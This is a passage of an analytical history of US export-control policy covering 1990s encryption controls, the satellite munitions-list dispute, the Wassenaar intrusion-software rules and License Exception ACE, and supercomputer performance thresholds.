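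Even the low figure averages $7 billion a year. FreedomWorks' *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy*, which used the institute's work to argue against the controls, put the domestic market for encryption products at just over $1 billion. Most of the forecast loss must therefore have come from other products and services that depended on encryption. Counting these losses is reasonable, but it requires guesses about how fast electronic commerce would grow and how much of that business customers would take elsewhere.

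Lost sales also overstate the cost to the country. Suppose a company loses a $100 sale that would have used $90 of labor and materials. If the company or someone else can use those resources elsewhere, the economy loses closer to $10. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* makes this point about export controls in general and estimates the loss from them in recent years at between $500 million and $14 billion. Such a wide range is a reason to distrust any precise figure for encryption alone.

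### The study that both sides could use

The National Research Council's 1996 report carried more weight because Congress had asked for it and the committee included people from the intelligence community. It recommended allowing exports of 56-bit DES and aligning policy more closely with the market. CDT's *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996) presented it as evidence that the existing policy was not working.

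But the council's fourth recommendation was that controls should be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated", according to the text that the activist John Gilmore sent to a cryptography mailing list (Gilmore (1996), in *NRC Cryptography Report*). The rule of January 2000 fits that description, although it went well beyond 56 bits.

The council's evidence on how licensing affected companies was more useful than the sales forecasts. Almost every industry witness complained that decisions were unpredictable. Small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether. The FBI, which supported controls, told the committee that the controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption inside the United States.

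### Why the controls gave way

Foreign competition, the industry's main argument, does not explain the timing of the transfer very well. Surveys had been finding hundreds of foreign encryption products for years, and in 1996 Clinton declared that exports could be harmful even where comparable foreign products existed. Companies could also legally move the work abroad by selling a program without encryption to a foreign partner that would add it. RSA Data Security had announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop encryption software.

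Europe may have mattered more than the total number of foreign products. By January 2000, American companies were warning that the European Union might let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries. The Bureau promised to keep American exporters from falling behind, and the October rule let them export to those markets with similar freedom.

The court cases fit the dates better, since the Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, four months before the White House announced its new policy. The ruling probably helps explain why the government freed published source code, which was what Bernstein wanted to share. It explains the rest of the policy less convincingly, because the government had already persuaded some judges, was seeking a rehearing, and could have made a narrow exception for academics without freeing commercial products.

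Electronic commerce explains why the controls gradually loosened before 1999. Officials first made exceptions for banks, then for health companies and online merchants, because each needed to protect customers' information. As more industries qualified, it became harder to say which legitimate businesses should be denied strong encryption. The January rule replaced these separate exceptions with one for all non-government customers.

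The policy lost its main purpose when key recovery failed. Since 1996 the government had let companies export strong encryption if they promised to build in access for officials. Once it stopped requiring those promises for 56-bit exports, the 56-bit limit no longer gave companies much reason to cooperate, and it protected little after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's demonstration. License Exception KMI was still in the regulations in 2000, but companies no longer needed it to sell strong products to most customers.

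The intelligence agencies' reasons are the hardest to establish, because the government kept them secret. The controls it kept offer some clues. Companies had to submit products for technical review, report many of their exports, and still get licenses for many sales to foreign governments, which are the agencies' most important targets. A reviewer works at Fort Meade, Maryland, where NSA has its headquarters. If NSA had concluded that strong encryption would spread anyway, it would have gained more from knowing how products worked and who bought them than from delaying their sale.

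This would also explain why the administration could accept the change without a vote in Congress. The industry campaign had made the old policy hard to defend, and George Washington University, where Hoffman worked, says that its survey was ["arguably" a cause of the new policy](#). The university's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* notes that the researchers presented their findings to Congress on June 10, 1999, three months before the announcement. But the survey mostly strengthened an argument that officials had rejected since 1993. By 1999 they no longer had the key recovery plan, which had given them a reason to reject it, and they had found a form of control that let them keep monitoring the products they released.

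## Classification by statute: commercial satellites moved to the munitions list and back

The Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Control List in 1996, the same year it moved most encryption. Encryption stayed there, but in 1998 Congress passed a law that put every satellite on the Munitions List. Presidents can usually move an item between the lists by regulation, but the law took away that power over satellites for 14 years.

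### The launch failures in China

Commercial satellites had been classified as munitions for most of the time since 1976 (Hoffner 2020, *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*). From 1988, US law allowed American companies to launch them on Chinese rockets, though from 1990 each launch needed a presidential waiver.

In 1995 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a satellite for the American company Hughes. Another failed in 1996 while carrying Intelsat 708, which the American company Space Systems Loral had built. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover more launches, so the launch company, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, set up a review committee. Engineers from Loral, Hughes and other Western firms joined it, but no US officials did.

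The committee disputed the Chinese analysis of the 1996 failure, identified two other possible points of failure and recommended more tests. The Defense Department concluded that this advice very likely led the Chinese to the real fault, according to a congressional report excerpted in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). Members of Congress worried because changes that make a launch rocket more reliable can also make a missile more reliable. The government fined both companies heavily.

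The engineers had broken an already strict rule by advising on the rocket without a State Department license. Such advice was a "defense service" and needed that license whichever department controlled the satellite, so moving satellites back to the Munitions List did not make it any more illegal. Supporters of the move still had reason for concern, because once Commerce had licensed a satellite, the company could discuss it with foreigners without further approval, and officials had fewer chances to notice when the discussion turned to the rocket.

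Congress acted on the allegations before the House committee investigating them, led by Representative Christopher Cox, had published its findings. Clinton signed the law on October 17, 1998 (Clinton 1998, *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act*), and the committee's report, known as the Cox Report, came out in 1999. Later accounts, including the Air Force Research Laboratory's, often attribute the law to the report, but these dates do not support that.

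### What the 1998 law fixed in place

The central provision of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* transferred "all satellites and related items" on the Commerce list to the Munitions List from March 15, 1999. It had no performance threshold, so a television satellite and a spy satellite were both munitions. "Related items" included fuel, test equipment and replacement parts.

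The law also required the Defense Department to monitor foreign launches at the exporter's expense. Helping to investigate a failed launch required a State Department license. These launch rules did not apply to NATO members or other major allies.

By 2012 satellites and their parts were the only dual-use items that a statute required the government to treat as weapons, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). Officials could take any other item off the munitions list when it became common in civilian trade. Removing satellites required a new act of Congress, so members had to vote for looser controls on a technology they associated with China. Bills to return communications satellites to Commerce failed in 2000 and 2001. A narrower 2004 proposal to let companies send marketing information to close allies without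 a license also failed.

Agencies can correct their own rules much faster. Commerce wrote new satellite entries in May 2014 and published corrections in the Federal Register six months later. After considering public comments, the State Department revised its half of the reform in an *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* that took effect in January 2017.

The statute also fixed priorities that officials would have changed. The U.S. government had to monitor the security of a table made to hold the satellite in Russia, even after the satellite had been moved to the rocket. But the law did not require monitoring of talks between American and Russian engineers about modifying a Russian engine for a new American rocket. The Defense Department could monitor those talks only at its own expense.

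Lawmakers who think an administration is too eager to approve sales may want a control set by statute, so that the administration cannot remove it. Some have proposed this for AI chips. The drawback is that the control stays the same when circumstances change. The 1998 law treated satellites the same way in 2012, when several countries could build them, as it had in 1999.

### How one part could control a whole satellite

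The State Department controls a munitions-list part inside a civilian product even when a foreign company built the product. Exporters call this the "see-through" rule.

Suppose a French company builds a $200 million satellite that contains one American valve worth $5,000. If the valve is on the Munitions List, the company needs US permission to sell the satellite to Brazil, and the Brazilian owner needs US permission to resell it elsewhere. If the valve is on the Commerce list, the 25 percent rule normally applies, so the company could use almost $50 million of controlled American parts and still sell the satellite to most countries without US permission.

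The Departments of Defense and State concluded that the see-through rule gave foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American suppliers, even for insignificant parts. An American valve supplier could lose a sale because it could not promise that the U.S. government would let the manufacturer deliver the finished satellite to its buyer.

In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space began marketing satellites without American parts, which it called "ITAR-free" after the regulations that govern the Munitions List. They appealed to customers partly because they could be launched on cheap Chinese rockets. The first was launched on a Chinese rocket in April 2005.

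Hoffner thinks people have exaggerated the importance of these satellites. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's business, had dropped them by 2013. The State Department found that the most profitable model, the Spacebus 4000, had always contained controlled American parts. Aeroflex, a New York supplier, had sold components for it without the necessary licenses and later paid a fine.

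This is good evidence that few complete satellites escaped the controls, but it is weaker evidence about parts. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes how the designers of a European star tracker, an instrument for determining which way a satellite is pointing, replaced American components with French ones. A small supplier can lose its export business this way even if no one sells a whole satellite as ITAR-free.

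### Market share before and after

The Satellite Industry Association (SIA), a Washington trade group, claimed that the US share of the world market had fallen from 75 to 45 percent in less than two years, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000). A column in Via Satellite (2000) reported that American companies had won 75 percent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites from 1995 to 1999, but only 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000. Most large communications satellites were geostationary, meaning that they stay above one point on the equator.

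The Air Force Research Laboratory studied the industry with the Commerce Department and measured the US share in three ways.

| US share of | Before the law (1994–98) | Transition (1999–2001) | After (2002–06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (from 1996) | 52% | 42% |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% | 66% | 62% |

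All three measures fell, but the revenue figures are hard to interpret because the industry's statistics count revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the customer ordered the satellite. Many satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 must therefore have been on order before the law took effect, so the law can explain only part of the 11-point fall in those years. Hoffner adds that customers had ordered many of the satellites in the "before" period while the State Department still controlled them. Contracts respond faster than revenue, but a few large orders can change the result for a seven-month period.

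The telecommunications downturn accounts for some of the rest. In the late 1990s American companies built dozens of satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, two low-orbit telephone networks. Both networks went bankrupt, and a third company, Teledesic, canceled its planned network. The US share of all communications satellites fell by 19 percentage points between the first and last periods, or by 10 points if low-orbit networks are left out.

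The downturn explains the American loss of share only to the extent that it hurt American companies more than others, as the failure of the low-orbit networks did. A downturn that hurt every manufacturer equally would have lowered revenue without changing anyone's share, but the laboratory's figures imply that world revenue averaged about $10 billion a year both before and after the law.

New competitors also took business. Europe's share of communications satellites launched rose from 9 to 23 percent between the first and last periods. The export controls probably helped European companies, but their governments also wanted domestic space industries for security and jobs. The State Department blamed competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. The department had an interest in defending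 its licensing record, but the growth of European industry supports part of its explanation.

The US share later recovered, which is the strongest evidence against blaming the controls for most of the decline. Hoffner reports that the share was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69 percent of revenue in 2013, when satellites were still on the Munitions List. It might have been higher without the controls, and the revenue figures include government satellites. But the recovery is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law was driving American manufacturers out of the market.

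### Estimates that blame the controls for everything

The before-and-after comparisons from SIA and Via Satellite do not separate the law's effects from those of other causes. Neither does a figure from the think tank CSIS, reported by Breaking Defense, that the US share of space commerce fell from about 70 percent to less than 30 percent by 2008.

Breaking Defense also reported an estimate from the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), which represents aerospace and defense manufacturers. It put US losses between 1999 and 2009 at $21 billion in satellite manufacturing revenue, or roughly $2 billion a year, and about 9,000 jobs a year. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's figures, average US revenue fell by $2.4 billion, from $6.6 billion a year before the law to $4.2 billion in 2002–06. AIA's estimate is therefore close to the entire decline, which leaves little of it to be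 explained by the downturn or European competition.

Government surveys of companies produced smaller estimates. In the 2007 study, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over four years, or about $590 million a year. They mainly blamed delays, and the government had denied fewer than 1 percent of their munitions license applications. Complying with the controls cost the industry another $49 million a year, with the heaviest burden on smaller suppliers.

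Commerce repeated the exercise on a larger scale in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). Of the 3,780 organizations that responded, 995 used the export control system for space products. About a third of these reported lost sales, totaling between $988 million and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012. Most put their losses below $2 million, but two companies estimated more than $100 million each.

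These surveys also have limits. Companies wanted looser rules and could not always know why a customer had bought elsewhere. But they also could not count customers who had never asked for a price. Some losses came more from confusion than from the controls. One large company turned down a Canadian order for magnets because it found the rules hard to decipher, although the customer believed the magnets were not controlled.

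The 2014 assessment also repeated the earlier study's account of the fall in revenue share without adding later years, when the share recovered. American companies, especially parts suppliers, probably lost some sales because of the controls, but none of these estimates isolates how much.

### How satellites returned to Commerce

The Satellite Industry Association (SIA) had been campaigning against the munitions-list controls since at least 2000. With the research firm Futron, it produced a study that attributed lost business to the controls. California's trade agency paid for the study, and many of the affected manufacturers were in the state.

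SIA also supplied the revenue data for the government's 2007 study, and SIA and AIA were among the organizations that reviewed its questionnaire and the list of companies that would receive it. The study therefore did not independently confirm the industry's claims, although the associations' involvement does not make its results wrong, since they knew the industry well.

The campaign gained a more persuasive ally in Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who sponsored a wider reform of export controls that began in 2009. Congress had also asked the Defense and State Departments to assess the risks of moving satellites off the munitions list. The departments concluded in an interim report in May 2011 that the risks were manageable, and SIA welcomed the report, according to SpaceDaily's *Satellite Industry Applauds Interim Assessment Of Satellite Export Control Policy* (2011).

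The final report of April 2012 recommended moving communications satellites without classified components, less capable imaging satellites, and many parts off the munitions list. The two departments acknowledged that these could still help a country with little experience in space build basic military systems, but they thought Commerce could manage the risk. Their licensing records suggested that much of the existing license review was unnecessary. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 license applications for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions and denied or returned only about six applications.

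The defense authorization act for 2013 restored the President's authority to remove satellites from the Munitions List, subject to conditions (Liang 2012, *Satellite Controls*; SpaceNews). The President had to notify Congress and determine that each removal was in the interest of national security. Satellites taken off the list still could not go to China, North Korea or state sponsors of terrorism.

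Hoffner thinks the ban on China did more to get the law passed than the argument about ITAR-free satellites. This seems right, because the industry had complained about foreign competition for more than a decade, while the ban addressed the fear that had led to the 1998 law. The Defense Department's support must have helped too, since Congress was more likely to trust its view of the security risks than a trade association's.

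In May 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security created entry 9A515 for spacecraft, along with entries for related equipment, software and technology. Most of the changes took effect that November. The 25 percent rule now applied to satellite parts in these entries, except on exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A European satellite containing a single controlled American connector still needed a US license to go to China, and officials would normally deny the license.

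When most commercial satellites left the munitions list, the State Department (2014) kept control of more sensitive satellites and of services for investigating launch failures, the activity that had started the dispute. The Aerospace Industries Association (2017) criticized the reform in a report section headed "Export Reform Fell Short and Took Too Long to Implement".

### Changes since 2024

In October 2024, Commerce removed license requirements for most spacecraft exports to Australia and the United Kingdom, and for certain spacecraft components going to more than 40 allies and partners, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Commerce and State also proposed moving more items off the Munitions List and making it easier to export for space tourism, research and official space agency programs. These changes were still only proposals in February 2026, according to *U.S. space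 export controls* (Mannino and Perry, 2026).

According to CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* (2026), companies called the State Department's proposed limits on radar, radio and infrared technology arbitrary because foreign competitors already sold comparable products. Foreign companies were also advertising "ITAR-free" products again. In June 2026, Commerce sent a follow-up rule to the White House for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB* (2026).

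On August 20, 2026, the President gave the State and Commerce Departments 120 days, until December 18, to update controls on space transportation technology, according to the White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026). The departments must review the controls again every two years. The Satellite Industry Association supported the policy, according to SatNews' *Satellite Industry Association Endorses White House Space Transportation Policy Directive* (2026).

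## Classification by function: intrusion software and the limits of a definition

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for breaking into computers to their dual-use list. These tools have no range, payload or key length to measure, so the members defined them by function. France and Britain had proposed the controls on human rights grounds, according to comments that EFF (2015) and others sent to BIS. The two countries wanted to restrict companies that sold governments the means to read a dissident's phone or search a whole country's internet traffic.

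### What the definition covers

To count as "intrusion software", a program must be designed or modified to get past a computer's defenses. It can do this by avoiding detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or by defeating features that stop the computer from running unsafe code. It must also do at least one of two further things:

- extract data from the device, or change data on it
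- change the normal course of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside

Debuggers, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost devices are exempt.

The list covered hardware and software for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software (US entries 4A005 and 4D004), such as a console that a police force uses to infect phones and collect their messages. It also covered the technical information ("technology") required to develop intrusion software (4E001.c). Members did not control intrusion software itself, which kept people from becoming exporters when they traveled with infected phones.

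The technology entry caused the most trouble. A researcher who finds a security flaw often writes an exploit, a short program that proves an attacker could use the flaw. An exploit may have to defeat the computer's protections and make it run outside instructions, as a spy's program does. The exploit was not controlled, but an unpublished explanation of how to build it could be. The delivery entries also covered some penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weaknesses. The definition applied whether or not the computer's owner had agreed to the intrusion, even though consent is the main difference between a test and a crime.

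Members defined the other new item, internet surveillance systems (5A001.j), more narrowly. The entry covers only systems that have every listed capability, including analyzing traffic on a network that serves a whole city or country and searching that traffic for details such as people's names. Firewalls do not meet several of these criteria. BIS later received far fewer comments on this entry than on the intrusion entries, which suggests that the intrusion entries caused trouble less because they defined items by function than because harmless products shared those functions.

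### The 2015 proposal

BIS proposed US rules on May 20, 2015, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015). Exporters would need a license for every country except Canada, and almost no license exceptions would apply. Officials would presume denial for products with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws unknown to the manufacturer, or "rootkit" capabilities, which hide an intruder's presence. Officials could also ask to see source code.

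Many penetration-testing products used encryption and already qualified for License Exception ENC. The proposal would have moved them to the new entries and taken that exception away. BIS expected to issue broad licenses to compensate, but acknowledged it did not know what effect the rule would have. It asked companies how many more licenses they would need and whether the rule would interfere with legitimate research.

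The proposal drew 264 comments, which "overwhelmingly opposed" it, according to the congressional hearing notice reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Wassenaar*. According to *Information Security Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021), the commenters' main complaints were that the entries described the wrong products, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the technology control could cripple research.

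Google told BIS that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, according to the company's security blog (Martin and Willis, 2015). Its engineers discussed flaws across borders in emails, bug-tracking systems and conversations, any of which could contain controlled information. Under the deemed export rules, a company might also need a license for a discussion between colleagues in the same American office. Synack, a security company that worked with researchers in 35 countries, said the rule would make its business untenable, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*.

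Academics objected too. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that its published answers to questions had left the language as broad and ambiguous as before.

Some of the difficulty came from the American draft. According to EFF (2015), Britain had adopted the same Wassenaar controls without restricting the reporting of flaws. But a narrower US rule would not have changed the Wassenaar text itself, which Google argued only the member states could properly fix.

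### The coalition and the hearing

Security companies including Symantec, FireEye and Synack formed the Coalition for Responsible Cybersecurity in July 2015 to oppose the rule. Help Net Security's *Coalition for Responsible Cybersecurity fights proposed export control regulations* describes their concerns about collaboration and the development of defensive products. Microsoft, Intel and Raytheon later joined. The coalition worked with BSA, the software association that had campaigned against encryption controls in the 1990s. Unlike in that campaign, the central argument was that the controls would make computers less safe, regardless of their effect on sales.

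Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on January 12, 2016. ExecutiveGov reported that Phyllis Schneck, a senior cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, warned that licensing could take weeks. Microsoft and Symantec wanted the government to take the text back to Wassenaar. All eight witnesses, from government and industry, agreed that it needed significant changes, according to *Industry Continues Push for Major Overhaul of Proposed Rule*, by the technology trade association CompTIA.

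In testimony quoted by HSToday, Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware said that more than half of the flaws outsiders reported to the company in 2015 came from people in Wassenaar countries, and that most of them would have needed an export license to make the report. The figure shows how much security work crosses borders. The licensing claim is doubtful, at least for Britain, if EFF was right about how Britain applied the control.

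### The renegotiation and License Exception ACE

The United States dropped the proposal and renegotiated the text at Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017. BIS attributes this decision to the comments and to pressure from Congress, industry, academics and civil society. In February 2017 the coalition and BSA asked the new Trump administration to keep negotiating and not to adopt the controls in the meantime, according to BSA (2017).

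Members agreed on three main changes that December:

- **Delivery tools:** The entries now covered "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of the vaguer "operation" and "communication".
- **Technology:** The control no longer applied to information exchanged to fix a flaw ("vulnerability disclosure") or to deal with an attack ("cyber incident response").
- **Updates:** Members exempted software that only provides basic updates and upgrades.

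BIS waited almost four years before publishing a new rule, on October 21, 2021. The rule created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without a license. The main restrictions depend on who receives the items. Exporters generally need a license to supply governments in several groups of countries, including China and Russia. They generally also need one to supply many private customers in a smaller group of countries, which includes China and Russia too. The exception does not cover embargoed countries.

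A company also cannot use ACE if it has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system "without authorization by the owner, operator or administrator". BIS thus addressed consent, which the definition had left out, in the license exception.

Penetration-testing products with controlled encryption stayed in the encryption category this time, so a company could add encryption to a hacking tool and export it under License Exception ENC. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this loophole in its May 2022 final rule by adding the same authorization condition to ENC.

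The 2021 rule drew only 12 comments. One company objected that it would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before talking to them. BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement, because governments could otherwise obtain the tools through people acting for them.

BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 170 more license applications a year, costing $2,520 in total. The estimate is rough because BIS based 50 of the 170 on general trade statistics, and the cost covers only the time spent filling in applications. A commenter called the estimate a gross underestimate but offered no alternative. Even so, 170 for the whole country is far fewer than Google alone had expected in 2015. The exception had not changed by August 2026, according to the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*.

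### The same bug report in 2013, 2015 and 2021

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a router made by a German company. The researcher privately sends the company an exploit and a note explaining how to build it, and neither plans to publish anything.

| Rules | The exploit | The note |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar text, 2013 | Not controlled | Controlled on a plain reading, but no US license needed until the United States adopted the text |
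| BIS proposal, 2015 | No license, according to BIS | Unclear |
| BIS rule, 2021 | Not controlled | No license, because the company will use it to fix the flaw |

The 2015 answer was unclear because BIS told researchers they could send a vendor working code without a license, but also that "information on how to prepare the exploit for delivery" was controlled. EFF could not see how a researcher could send the code without also sharing that information. BIS also pointed out that published information was exempt, but this did not help when companies fixed flaws without disclosing them.

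BIS addressed this situation in *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) and concluded that no license is needed. The result can change with the recipient. If the researcher sends the note to a colleague in Germany who has no role in fixing the flaw, the exemption for vulnerability disclosure does not apply, but ACE does. Sending it to a colleague in China with no such role would require a license. If a Chinese ministry uses the router, the researcher can send the note to the staff responsible for fixing the flaw, but would need a license to send them a controlled tool for delivering the exploit.

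### Whether the control reached its targets

Human rights groups supported the control but did not want to restrict security research. The campaign group Privacy International expected the 2015 proposal to require licenses for some penetration-testing products, as it explained in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*. In its comments to BIS, it called effective controls on surveillance exports necessary, but asked for a revised proposal, exceptions for some items, and clearer Wassenaar language to protect researchers. Companies asked for some of the same changes, and Microsoft called the purpose of the control "worthy". The main disagreement was over whether governments should apply the control before fixing it.

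There is little public evidence of how many harmful sales the intrusion software control has prevented. In 2016 Italy withdrew a general export license from Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold intrusion systems to governments. The company then had to seek approval for individual sales outside the European Union. But BSA (2017) argued that the controls had failed to reach their intended targets in some countries and that governments enforced them inconsistently. BSA was campaigning to change the text, though the different British and American approaches support its point about inconsistency.

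The control also depends on where the seller is. Israel, where the spyware company NSO Group is based, is not a Wassenaar member. In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its new rule, BIS put NSO on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply. This restricted NSO's access to American technology but did not directly stop it from selling spyware.

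The EAR are also limited to items and information and do not cover services. BIS says running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, even if the client is abroad. Remote use became a larger problem in June 2026, when Commerce cited cyber capability as grounds for its order on Anthropic's AI models.

### Amending the list after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

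The 2017 repair was possible because every Wassenaar member, including Russia, accepted it. Any one member can block a proposal by objecting. A government proposes a change, technical experts from the member states discuss it, and members approve agreed changes at a meeting each December.

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the list, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual Use Export Control List*. The other members cannot easily expel Russia, because it would not vote for its own removal. An analysis quoted by the trade journal WorldECR (2024) argues that Russia values membership partly because it can block proposals that might harm its interests.

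Members still agree on smaller changes. In December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed-surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems from the control lists, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The 42 members planned to meet again in December 2026.

For more important technologies, like-minded governments now agree on controls among themselves and adopt them separately. In September 2024 BIS added controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment. It also created a license exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to match the American rules.

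The European Union followed in 2025. All its member states had accepted commitments to control additional items by May 23, and the European Commission (2025) explained that Russia's behavior had made it difficult for the existing groups to reach decisions. Putting the items on the EU list gave all 27 countries the same controls. The new list, which included quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, took effect on November 15, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual Use List*. The research institute SIPRI reports that a growing number of states have adopted controls on items that Russia blocked.

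Countries outside Wassenaar are also adding controls. In July 2025 Malaysia introduced controls on exporting high-performance AI chips or moving them through its territory, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025).

Matching national controls avoid the Russian veto, but governments have to keep their rules similar without a shared list. The intrusion software case suggests this will be difficult, since Britain and the United States interpreted even an agreed text differently. If members found a similar mistake in the Wassenaar list today, Russia could block the correction. Each government could still write its own exception, as BIS did with ACE, but exporters might then face exceptions that vary by country.

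## Performance thresholds: from supercomputers to AI chips

The same computer can model the weather or a nuclear explosion, depending on its software, so regulators cannot sort computers by function the way they tried to sort hacking tools. Since the early 1990s they have controlled exports of the fastest machines, assuming that the most demanding military work needs more speed than most civilian customers do.

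As fast computers become common, a fixed limit on speed covers more and more ordinary products. A limit on key length goes out of date differently, because a 40-bit key protected its user less each year. Buyers can also get around a speed limit by joining several slower machines together, and manufacturers can design products to fall just below it.

### MTOPS and its repeated increases

From 1991, the Commerce Department rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The calculation began with the maximum number of arithmetic operations a processor could do in a second. Operations on 64-bit numbers counted in full, and operations on shorter, less precise numbers counted for less (two-thirds at 32 bits). A computer with several processors was rated at nearly the sum of its processors' ratings, so eight processors of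 1,750 MTOPS each made a computer of 12,250 MTOPS.

In 1992 the department defined a supercomputer as any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). By 2004 most new desktop computers performed at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Western Europe, Japan and other close partners could buy any computer without a license, while Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. Most of the debate was about "Tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The table shows the performance level above which a civilian buyer in Tier 3 needed a license, by the date of the rule or announcement.

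| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Military buyers faced lower limits until August 2000, when the two merged.

Officials chose these numbers by looking at what would soon be on sale. In August 2000 they expected computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. That limit marked what they thought they could still control, rather than the point where the danger began. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticized this method in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). By law, the President had to tell Congress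 about every significant military use of computers up to a new limit. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report covered only 22.

Congress made the threshold harder to change. A November 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The President could raise that threshold only after a 180-day wait. In the fall of 1999, Apple began selling a personal computer, the G4, that exceeded the existing threshold. The government had announced a higher one in July, but it did not take effect until January 2000, and until then there were more than 50 countries where Apple could not sell the G4.

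### Clusters of ordinary machines

MTOPS rated one computer at a time, but by the late 1990s anyone could build a powerful system by connecting cheap ones. The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory confirmed in February 2000 that people had used commercially available parts to build clusters with up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President set that August. Connecting the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, according to the laboratory, and a research center in India already had a cluster.

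Clusters could only partly replace supercomputers. They performed at best about a third as well as the leading parallel machines, and officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Some problems cannot be divided among separate machines, so controls on single computers could still hinder work on them, although nobody had established how much of that work had military importance.

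GAO collected 12 ideas for fixing the system. One was to test computers on a standard task, but industry representatives warned that designers would find ways around any test. A Defense Department official suggested measuring how quickly a processor could draw data from memory. Another proposal was to control the equipment that links computers, but officials and companies considered this impractical because so many countries made such equipment. Memory speed and links between chips both became issues again when the government wrote rules for AI chips.

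### The computer industry's coalition

The trade associations had opposed the 1997 law before it passed. CCIA's *Don't Turn Back the Clock on Computer Exports* (1997) called it futile to control machines that the government had found two years earlier to be widely available. In 1998 about a dozen companies and trade groups founded the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, according to National Journal. Its members came to include Apple, Dell, IBM and Intel, along with CCIA and the Computer Systems Policy Project, both of which had campaigned against encryption controls. The coalition's co-chair, Dan Hoydysh of the computer company Unisys, had developed computer export policy at the Bureau of Export Administration.

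The coalition first wanted Congress to repeal the 1997 provisions, but it met "a very determined opposition", Hoydysh said in an August 2000 interview recorded in the University of North Carolina's *Advocate Summary*. It settled for a shorter wait. The House voted 415 to 8 to cut the wait from 180 days to 60, and the change became law that October. Full repeal failed again in 2003, when the House rejected it 217 to 207.

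The coalition also worked to keep the limit rising. *Statement of Dan Hoydysh* (2000), the coalition's testimony to a Senate committee, forecast that servers with four of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon exceed 23,700 MTOPS and listed foreign companies that planned to sell them. The President's reports relied on industry forecasts of this kind. In the interview on August 3, Hoydysh knew the next limit would be 28,000, several weeks before the President sent Congress the justification for it.

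This is evidence of close contact between the industry and officials, but not that lobbying made the limit rise faster. Chips were improving quickly regardless of the coalition, and GAO, which wanted better protection for national security, agreed that MTOPS no longer worked. The coalition's clearest achievement was the 60-day wait.

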